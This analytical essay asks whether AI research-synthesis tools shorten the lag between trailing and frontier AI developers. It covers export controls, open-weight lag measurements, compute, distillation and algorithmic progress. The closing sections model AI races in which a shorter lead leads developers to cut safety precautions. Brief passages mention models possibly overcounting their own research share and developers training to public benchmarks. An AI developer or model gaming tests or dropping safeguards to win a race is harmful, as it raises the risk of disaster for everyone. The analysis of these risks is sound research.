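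The groups furthest behind seem to gain least from these tools. A university without dependable electricity can't train a competitive language model, however well its researchers know the literature. The trailing developers most likely to benefit already have engineers and some computing power, and mainly lack time or contacts. Many Chinese laboratories fit that description, as do well-funded start-ups elsewhere.

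### Blocked accounts and downloaded models

However, American companies and the US government have tried to keep some groups, including Chinese laboratories, from using the best models. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether this stopped scientists there from using it. They trained a program to recognise the wording of early ChatGPT and applied it to preprints. By August 2023, about 12.6% of the preprints showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in the blocked countries than elsewhere.

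More than 80% of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, where use was already high before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public at the end of that August, so domestic substitutes can't explain the higher use in blocked countries. Blocking may still have reduced use, because scientists who struggle with English have more reason to use ChatGPT and might have used it even more without the block. Bao and colleagues tried to account for language by comparing Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found higher use in the blocked ones. But their data end in March 2024, before OpenAI tightened its enforcement that July. On arXiv, where most machine-learning papers appear, the difference was small, and it was not statistically significant in the first months after ChatGPT's release.

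The US government went further on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to switch off both models for every customer. It could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The government withdrew the order on 30 June. Fable 5 then returned gradually, while MLex (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was cleared for release to American organisations, with wider access to follow.

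A small firm in Ohio lost access to the models, as did one in Shanghai, but this probably had little effect on anyone's literature searches. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, and a research-synthesis tool depends as much on its index of papers as on the model that reads them. OpenScholar, for example, did well in its tests with a model of only 8 billion parameters.

Open-weight research agents, such as QUEST, avoid these restrictions. Alibaba has released another, Tongyi DeepResearch, with about 30 billion parameters. When compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common, its weights take up about 15 gigabytes and fit on one good graphics card.

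*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chinese developers made such models easier to adopt. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, came with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, but the licences for its R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 let people use, change and redistribute the models freely. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8%. Download counts don't show what people did with the models, and probably few people used them to read papers.

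Businesses turned to open models during the Fable outage, according to The Economist. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, use of Chinese models tripled from May to June 2026, while use of the leading American laboratories' models rose by two-thirds. The outage may not be the only reason Chinese models gained more, because Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released a strong and cheap model the same month.

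The earlier 120-day example suggests that a ban on hosted tools would matter little if the team had a reasonably good substitute. With an open model that doubles its reading speed instead of tripling it, the team would spend 7.5 days reading instead of 5 and catch up two and a half days later. Without any substitute, it would lose ten days. A ban on agents that run long experiments could delay the team more, because open models remain further behind in complex work of that kind, according to a Mozilla report that The Economist cites.

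Restrictions on processors are harder to avoid. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on renting advanced chips through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to the law firm Jones Day, suppliers need a licence if they know that Chinese entities, among others, will get remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (*United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). An Nvidia H100 processor counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. An open research agent needs one processor, or perhaps eight for a large model, which is far below the threshold. The team can still use the agent to read as much research as it likes, but it may struggle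 to find processors for a large training run.

The rule also covers remote computing that companies use to train or supply models for these customers, so it could affect some hosted services. The Economist reports that the Chinese government is also considering limits on foreigners' access to its technology, which could include downloads of open models. Existing copies would keep working, but a small firm in Europe or India that wanted a better model would have to wait for someone else to release one.

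### What the leaders do with their own systems

Leading laboratories use AI for much more than reading. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to classify the work, and they may have overcounted. If they overcounted to the same degree in both months, the rise is more believable than the 26% figure.

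The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people decide what to work on. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

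Neither company has said how much of this is reading. Research and development also includes writing code, running experiments and working out why they failed, so a system could lead a quarter of it while reading few papers. The figures therefore don't show how much leaders gain from literature tools, but they do suggest that leaders gain from AI in far more than the 4% of their work that the earlier example assigned to reading.

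AI can do a large share of a company's work without making the company much faster. If Claude did 26% of Anthropic's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, Anthropic would finish 100 days of work in 74, a 35% increase in pace. To double its pace, it would have to cut the total time in half. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling, which is what one would expect even if the 26% figure is accurate.

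In the 120-day example, faster reading saves the ten-person team ten days, but a rise of about 9% in the leader's pace would be enough to keep the capability gap as wide as before. The team can rent coding agents too, which would speed up some of its other 105 days. Whether the team then keeps up depends on how much better the leader's internal systems are than the ones it sells, and on how many agent-run experiments each side can afford.

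## What has kept trailing developers close to the frontier

Since 2023, the best open-weight models have, on average, stayed within a few months of the best closed ones. Most of their developers have had much less computing power than the leaders and, recently, less published information about the leaders' methods. Research-synthesis tools may have helped them keep up, but several other factors have also helped, and the lag is hard to measure.

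Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones because outsiders can test both and look up when each came out. This is only a rough substitute for comparing trailing developers with leaders, because some trailing developers keep their models closed and some leading companies, including OpenAI and Google, also release open models.

### Counting back to an equal score

Researchers usually measure how far an open model trails closed ones by taking its score on the day its weights appear and finding the first day a closed model scored as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level.

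By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out. If each new open model is 90 days behind on release and the next one follows 60 days later, the lag rises from 90 to 150 days and averages 120. Release-day figures are therefore lower than averages over a whole period.

Raschka gives release-day lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model in early December.

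The lag also depends on what counts as a match. The 130 days for R1 are counted from the day OpenAI previewed o1. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) used different tests and found R1 12.1 points short. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, so the lag on those tests was 8.5 months, about twice as long.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, allowing for noise in the scores. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. To test this, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated its combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It counted the open model as having caught up if it came out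 ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was six months under a stricter rule, which required the open model's own ECI estimate to be higher.

The choice of rule affects how far behind Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, appears to be. Its ECI was 151.6, with an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so under the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But Gemini 3 Pro's range was about 151 to 161, which overlaps Kimi K2.6's so much that the two might count as equal under the lenient rule.

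Over the same five months, the average capability gap was 8 ECI points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so an 8-point gap seems large for a four-month lag. The lenient rule probably explains part of the mismatch, because it shortens the lag without changing the gap.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of 7 points since January 2023. Its notes give a more exact figure of 3.5 months for the lag, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, so the later rise to four months could easily be noise. The lag also varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

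### Why the true lag may be longer

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figures may understate the gap. First, open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, so open-weight developers may be working harder to raise their scores on public tests. Second, the leaders don't release all of their best models.

Training for public tests can make a trailing developer look much closer to the frontier than it is. OpenAI's ECI score rose by about a point a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so a developer that gained three points by training on tasks that resemble the tests would appear to have closed three months of the gap. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute that preference partly to Anthropic's better software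 around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

Release dates can also hide how early a leader reached a capability. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to the same analysis. If another model matched GPT-4 within 130 days of that release, it would have been 348 days behind the end of GPT-4's training. If a leader spends longer testing a model before release, the measured lag shrinks even though the trailing developer has not become faster.

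In September 2026, Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, found that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task a model can complete, in human working time. Mozilla calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would take the lead in about eleven months, which is a reason to be careful with trends fitted to so few models.

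Mozilla's four-month figure also describes models that run on large hosted systems. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. The practical lag is considerably longer for a team that has to use its own hardware.

Several groups have measured the lag in cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which used 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks on computer networks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts to measure the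 length of task that models could complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI made for cyber tests. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) makes a looser comparison between the company's own Claude Mythos Preview and Z.ai's open GLM-5.3.

| Evidence on cyber capability | Lag of open-weight models |
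|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | About 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, length of task | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 months |
| Anthropic, GLM-5.3 compared with Mythos Preview | Within 5 months |

AISI put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025, so it has probably fallen. AISI considers its network simulations weaker evidence because there were fewer of them, and because a model can fail by lacking cyber skill or by losing track of a long plan. It also did not tune the open models for its tests, which may make the models look slightly worse than they are.

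A lag of several months can mean a large difference in capability. The Decoder reports that the length of cyber tasks the leading models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus found that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by the same 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks only about half as long.

### A tenth of the computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on how developers with less computing power might compete. The essay argues that anything that helps both sides equally leaves the tenfold difference unchanged, so a method has to help the poorer developer more to close the gap.

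How much a tenfold difference matters can be estimated from past models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to its training compute, release date and developer:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log c + δ + ν + ε.

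Here y is the score, c is the training compute, δ is the progress all developers share, ν is the effect specific to a company, and ε is the effect specific to a model. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. With ten times the compute, a model that got half the questions right would get about 69% right.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance, company differences about 14% and shared progress only a few per cent. The rest, almost half, was particular to individual models. Compute mattered much more at the frontier, where it accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first part of the period and 88% in the last, while the compute used for the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold.

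These percentages are consistent because the best model is usually a very large one and gets most of its score from its size, while two models of similar size can differ a lot because of how their developers trained them. Over the period, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. For a low score that a model had already reached by January 2023, the smallest adequate model from a major developer needed 50 times less compute by the end of the period. A trailing developer can therefore copy an old result with far less compute, but this helps it much less in overtaking the leader.

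Mertens and colleagues include in the company differences anything that makes a company's models consistently more efficient, such as better data, good engineering and training on the outputs of stronger models. The differences therefore do not measure how much a developer could learn by reading about its rivals' methods. The researchers estimate that Microsoft used compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Microsoft's result may be due largely to its small Phi models, which it trained heavily on synthetic text, so it is not evidence that Microsoft would have beaten DeepSeek at training a frontier model.

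Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for release date and compute, a developer's 90th-percentile model used compute 41 times as efficiently as its 10th-percentile model. Some of this gap reflects models built for special purposes. But it also suggests that developers don't fully control, or perhaps understand, what makes their own models efficient. If no one understands it, research-synthesis tools have no explanation to find.

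The data end in March 2025, and the compute formula covers only model size and the amount of training text. It probably misses much of the reinforcement learning that reasoning models now receive, so the percentages may be out of date for the newest systems.

Even so, the importance of compute offers a simple explanation for the steady gap. Fogelson and colleagues cite research in which a general capability score rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. If that holds, a developer that always has a tenth of the leader's compute stays the same number of points behind, however quickly both improve. Epoch AI guesses that the ratio of compute between American and Chinese developers has not changed much, and that this has kept the capability gap similar. It also quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, who thinks the gap may really be widening.

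### Knowing that it can be done

When a leading developer succeeds with an approach, trailing developers learn that it is worth funding. A developer with ten ideas for improving a model's reasoning might only be able to afford to test two properly. If a rival's product shows that one of the ten works, the developer can spend its whole budget on that one. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after the first had done it. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

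Cloutier and colleagues describe the history of language models as a cycle in which a leading laboratory makes an advance, then others work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap until the next advance. They divide this history into three eras, choose benchmarks suited to each, and measure how long open models took to match an early closed one. Open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, the starting point of the first era, in July 2024. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up in the reasoning era, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 in the era of agents that carry out long tasks.

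The analysis concludes that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era, but three eras give only two comparisons. If the third era starts with GPT-5.2, another model the analysts considered, open models took six months to catch up, about 30% less than in the reasoning era. The analysis also measures the time to match an era's first closed model, not the latest one. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

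Trailing developers can find out what a leader did by reading, testing its product and talking to people, but they still need to run experiments. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. It also says that a developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a training run.

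If the final training run takes three months of a four-month lag, only one month is left for reading and everything else, unless the developer started before the leader's release, as many probably did. Developers could also add a new training stage to an existing model instead of starting again, as DeepSeek did when it built R1 on V3. Reading could then take up a larger share of a shorter project.

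### Hiring people and downloading models

Engineers who change jobs take their tacit knowledge with them, and some have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a smaller French developer. But people move in the other direction too, especially from universities to large companies. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also says that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring may therefore help the leaders at least as much as it helps trailing developers, although nobody appears to have measured by how many days a new hire shortens a developer's lag.

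An open-weight model saves a developer the cost of the first and largest stage of training. ByteDance's *DAPO*, for example, started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, so all the effort could go into teaching it to reason. Leaders gain less from open weights because they already have better models, though they can study an open model for ideas.

However, large open models are hard for small teams to run or modify themselves. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's setup for running it lists at least 64 specialised processors. Training it further would take more processors. The ten-person team could pay for access to a hosted copy, but to modify a model it would probably choose a smaller one, which would be further behind the frontier.

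The supply of open models also depends on companies that could stop releasing them. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued publicly for open models, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first, and Alibaba seemed to be moving the same way. A trailing developer whose method depends on a good open model could end up a year behind if the companies it relies on stopped.

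### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation probably gives trailing developers a larger relative advantage than the other channels, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI calls distillation the most compelling explanation it found for how developers with little computing power might keep up, and notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs.

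Distillation needs little data. A developer can distil R1 into another model with about 4 billion tokens, around 1/3,700 of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, thinks that amount could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training.

The amount of computing power that distillation saves is disputed because it depends on the test used to measure it. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models, the savings in pre-training compute appeared to be a hundredfold or more on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only several-fold on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The smaller distilled models also retained less of R1's ability.

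| Model | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |

On mathematics tests alone, distillation appears to have almost closed the gap, at least for the largest of these models. Across a wider range of tests, Epoch AI thinks distillation probably gives a several-fold saving. One piece of evidence is that Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Olmo 3 was trained, so it accounts for at most a factor of six there.

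If distillation makes a developer's compute go three times as far, a tenfold compute disadvantage shrinks to about 3.3-fold; if five times as far, it shrinks to twofold. Either gain would help a great deal but still leave the developer behind, and a developer that only imitates a stronger model has no obvious way to surpass it. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to require reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, and a trailing developer still has to build and pay for that.

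Leading developers could weaken this channel by keeping their strongest models private or selling them only to selected customers, though they would lose revenue. Trailing developers would then have to rely more on published methods, which might make research-synthesis tools more important.

### How fast the cost of an old result falls

Together, these channels reduce the computing power needed to reach a level of capability that some model has already reached. Researchers call this catch-up algorithmic progress, although better data also contributes to it. Progress at the frontier is different because no developer has yet shown that the next level is possible or produced outputs to learn from.

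*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better pre-training methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as using about 22,000 times more compute would have, a gain of roughly threefold each year. Compute itself doubled about every six months, which would multiply it by around 260,000 over nine years, so the paper tentatively concluded that compute had contributed more.

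The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in December 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several capability levels on the Artificial Analysis index, the analysis identified the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median line implied a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average of the lines implied about 60-fold. The analysis's overall expected rate is about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

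A simple calculation connects these rates to the lag. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of a each year, a developer with 1/G of the leader's compute can reach the result after

ln G ÷ ln a years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with a third of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 12 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 5.7 months |
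| 16-fold | 10 months | 4.8 months |
| 60-fold | 6.7 months | 3.2 months |

Even at the fastest rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute would trail by nearly seven months, which is longer than most measured lags. The measured lags may be shorter because the tenfold figure compares whole budgets, and the difference between two training runs may be smaller. Practice on public tests may also make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are. Distillation can't explain the discrepancy, because MIRI's rates already include models that learned from stronger ones.

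R1 fits the table badly. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative, yet by Raschka's measure the lag was only 130 days. Reasoning training was a sudden improvement that companies could add to existing models with little extra compute, so a steady yearly rate describes it poorly.

The fastest rates are also open to doubt because each line is based on a handful of models. Epoch AI points out in a newsletter on software progress that lines drawn this way can give absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold fall in a year. Outliers like this affect the median less than the average, so MIRI's median of 16 is probably more reliable than its average of 60.

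The choice of starting model can also distort a trend line. If the first model to reach some level of capability used far more compute than it needed, as Epoch suspects of xAI's Grok 3, the next efficient model will make progress look extraordinarily fast. The drop in compute is real for anyone trying to match Grok 3, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a developer could match a leader that had used its compute well.

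Later models may also be better prepared for the benchmarks. Many reason at length before answering, which moves some of the cost from training to use. A developer that spends less on training but ten times as much on every answer saves less overall than it saves on training. Epoch's best guess, which allows for training after the first stage, is a tenfold fall each year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold.

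### Better data, which few developers describe

The source of this progress matters more to the ten-person team than its exact speed. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI doubts that changes in the models' design explain so much, and suggests that most of the gain came from better data. Developers used to train on raw text from the web, but now they filter it, adjust the mixture and add synthetic examples aimed at the tasks they care about. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the ability of a model called BERT and was trained with 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

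Part of the measured gain may also come from a few methods that work better at larger scale. In experiments with 10¹⁵ operations, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design, and 26 times less at thirty times that scale. Such methods help large developers more than small ones, even if both read the same paper. But these experiments were tiny compared with modern training runs, and Epoch warns against relying too heavily on the single study that reported them.

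If Epoch is right that data drives much of the catch-up, research-synthesis tools can offer only limited help, because leading companies disclose so little about their data. A trailing developer may gain more by having a strong model write its training examples. Epoch doesn't think data is the full explanation, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

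### Better tools, fewer disclosures and a similar lag

AI research-synthesis tools went from answering questions about papers in 2024 to rerunning published code almost perfectly in 2026. Over roughly the same period, companies disclosed less about their strongest models. The lag between trailing developers and the frontier might be expected to have shrunk if the tools mainly helped those developers, and should have grown if reduced disclosure hurt them badly.

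The lag shows no clear trend over this period. Raschka found release-day lags of 71 days in July 2024, 130 in January 2025 and 64 in November 2026. Epoch's average rose slightly, while AISI's estimate for cyber tasks fell. In Mozilla's figures, reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, the average gap on leading benchmarks fell from 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 to 0.5 that August. It was smallest in February 2025, at almost nothing, before the best research-synthesis tools existed, and rose to 3.3 points by mid-2026.

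A steady lag doesn't show that the tools had no effect. Suppose that between 2024 and 2026 secrecy added 25 days to the lag, better distillation removed 15, and the tools removed 10. The lag would be unchanged, but without the tools it would have grown by 10 days. A shorter lag wouldn't have shown that the tools worked either, because trailing developers could have bought more processors, or the leaders could have spent longer testing their models before release.

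The measurements are also too noisy to reveal an effect of the likely size. In the 120-day example, a tool that tripled reading speed saved ten days. The five release-day lags that Raschka gives for flagship open models range from 64 to 175 days, with a standard deviation of about 46. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a ten-day difference at the usual significance level would require more than 300 releases from before the tools and as many from after, but only a few flagship open models come out each year.

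An experiment could isolate the effect more easily. Researchers could give many small teams the same open-weight model, the same budget for processors and a target score that another group had already reached. A random half would get a research-synthesis tool, and the other half an ordinary search engine. The researchers would record how many days each team needed to reach the target and how many training runs failed.

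The experimenters could also remove the most useful papers from the libraries of half the teams in each group. If the tool works by finding published solutions, it should save those teams much less time. This would show how much secrecy reduces the tool's benefit, which the history of model releases can't show. The experiment would have to use small models to be affordable, so it would miss problems that appear only in very large runs.

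Researchers could make an easier comparison using records of past methods. For each method, they could note whether its developer published the details promptly and how long others took to match the result. Suppose the average lag for published methods fell from 120 to 100 days after good tools arrived, while the lag for secret ones fell from 150 to 140. More computing power might explain ten days of improvement in both groups, and the tools might explain the other ten for published methods. This estimate would be wrong if something else had shortened the lag more for one group than for the other. Better distillation, for instance, probably helps most when the method is secret, which would make the tools look less useful than they were.

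Neither comparison would show whether trailing developers gain more than leaders do. That would require a leading laboratory to run a similar experiment on its own engineers, with access to its private records, and publish the result.

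## How a shorter lead could reduce the care taken over safety

Even a small change in the lag could matter if leading laboratories use their lead to make their systems safe. This is the last of the five claims, and the argument for it predates AI research tools.

Bostrom (2017), a philosopher then at Oxford, asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* what would happen if AI developers released their code and published their ideas as promptly as they could. He reasoned that everyone would have the same algorithms, so developers would differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them would be near the front, and the race to build AI far more capable than people would be tighter in its last stages.

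In a close race, a leader can't stop to work on safety without losing its lead. Bostrom imagines that a way to control an advanced system takes six months to design, build and test after everything else works. A developer only four months ahead would lose its lead before finishing. If enough rivals were that close, at least one would probably go ahead without safeguards.

A leader in a close race also risks losing its lead if it uses safety measures that make its system worse. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could use the slow version for a while and look for a better method, but one with a short lead would have to give up either the safety measures or its lead.

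He calls his analysis tentative and notes that openness today may do little harm, because whatever developers publish now would have spread anyway by the last stage of the race. A project could start open and close later, roughly as OpenAI and Google have done. A research-synthesis tool differs a little from a paper here, because a 2026 paper will be out of date by 2030, while the tool will still be able to digest new papers in minutes if people are still publishing useful ones.

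### Lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this idea. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

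Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The case closest to Bostrom's argument is the one in which every team knows every other team's capability. Let D be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team, and let the leader choose safety s. To win, the second team has to set its own safety just below s − D, and that is also roughly what it can then expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). So it cuts corners to win only if

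s − D > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > D/e.

The leader avoids this challenge as long as its safety is no higher than D/e. Going lower would only make its own success less likely, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result for any number of teams, with D as the gap between the top two.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. The second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 to it (0.6 × 0.5). If the lead were 0.2 and the leader stayed at 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which it would prefer to the 0.3 it gets from letting the leader win. The leader therefore drops to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

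| Enmity | Safety with a lead of 0.6 | Safety with a lead of 0.3 | Safety with a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In this model, shortening the lead does not reduce safety as long as the lead remains larger than the enmity. Below that point, any further shortening reduces safety, and the reduction is greater when enmity is low, because a leader with friendlier rivals was taking more care to begin with.

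The lead here is a capability gap, so the changes in the gap from the earlier 120-day example can be applied to this model. When the tool tripled everyone's reading speed and reading was 4% of the leader's work, the gap shrank by 5.8%. A lead of 0.3 would become 0.283, safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.565, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 43.5%. When the leader could also search its private records, the gap grew by 1.9%, and the formula gives slightly more safety. These figures show only the direction of the effect, because one unit of lead in the model is the amount of capability a developer would give up for complete safety, and nobody knows what that amount is for a real laboratory.

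Several of the assumptions are strong. The model assumes one race with one prize, in which the higher score always wins and only the winner's precautions matter. It also assumes that safety never helps a team. In practice, a chatbot that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell, and a company whose system harms people can be sued or regulated. Those pressures would keep safety above zero even when teams are tied, the case in which the formula gives zero.

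### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared three states of knowledge, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and a larger μ means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster.

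| Setting | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. Teams that know every team's capability take risks whenever the top two are close, however strong they are, so full knowledge is the most dangerous case in the second row.

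The knowledge in question is about how far rivals have got rather than the methods they used, so this is not a case against publishing. A laboratory that sells an AI model but hides its training method lets rivals measure its capability while making that capability harder to copy. In the formal model, this leaves everyone's position known and makes D larger, so the leader can take more care over safety. A research-synthesis tool mostly has the opposite effect, because it spreads methods and adds little to what public test scores already show about who is ahead.

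Adding teams also shortens the average lead. When every team's capability is known, the average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). Going from two teams to five halves this gap and, if enmity and μ are both 0.5, raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. But the model assumes that each new team is as likely as any other to be the best. A tool that helps fifty university groups but still leaves them far behind adds no contenders for the lead.

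### Adding luck, and rivals with little to lose

The team with the better score doesn't always win a real race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck into the model, with two states in place of the teams. State i wins with probability

exp(m·kᵢ) ÷ [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)],

where k is a state's capability minus its safety and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. An advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's choice becomes lead divided by enmity again, so the earlier formula is the extreme case of this one.

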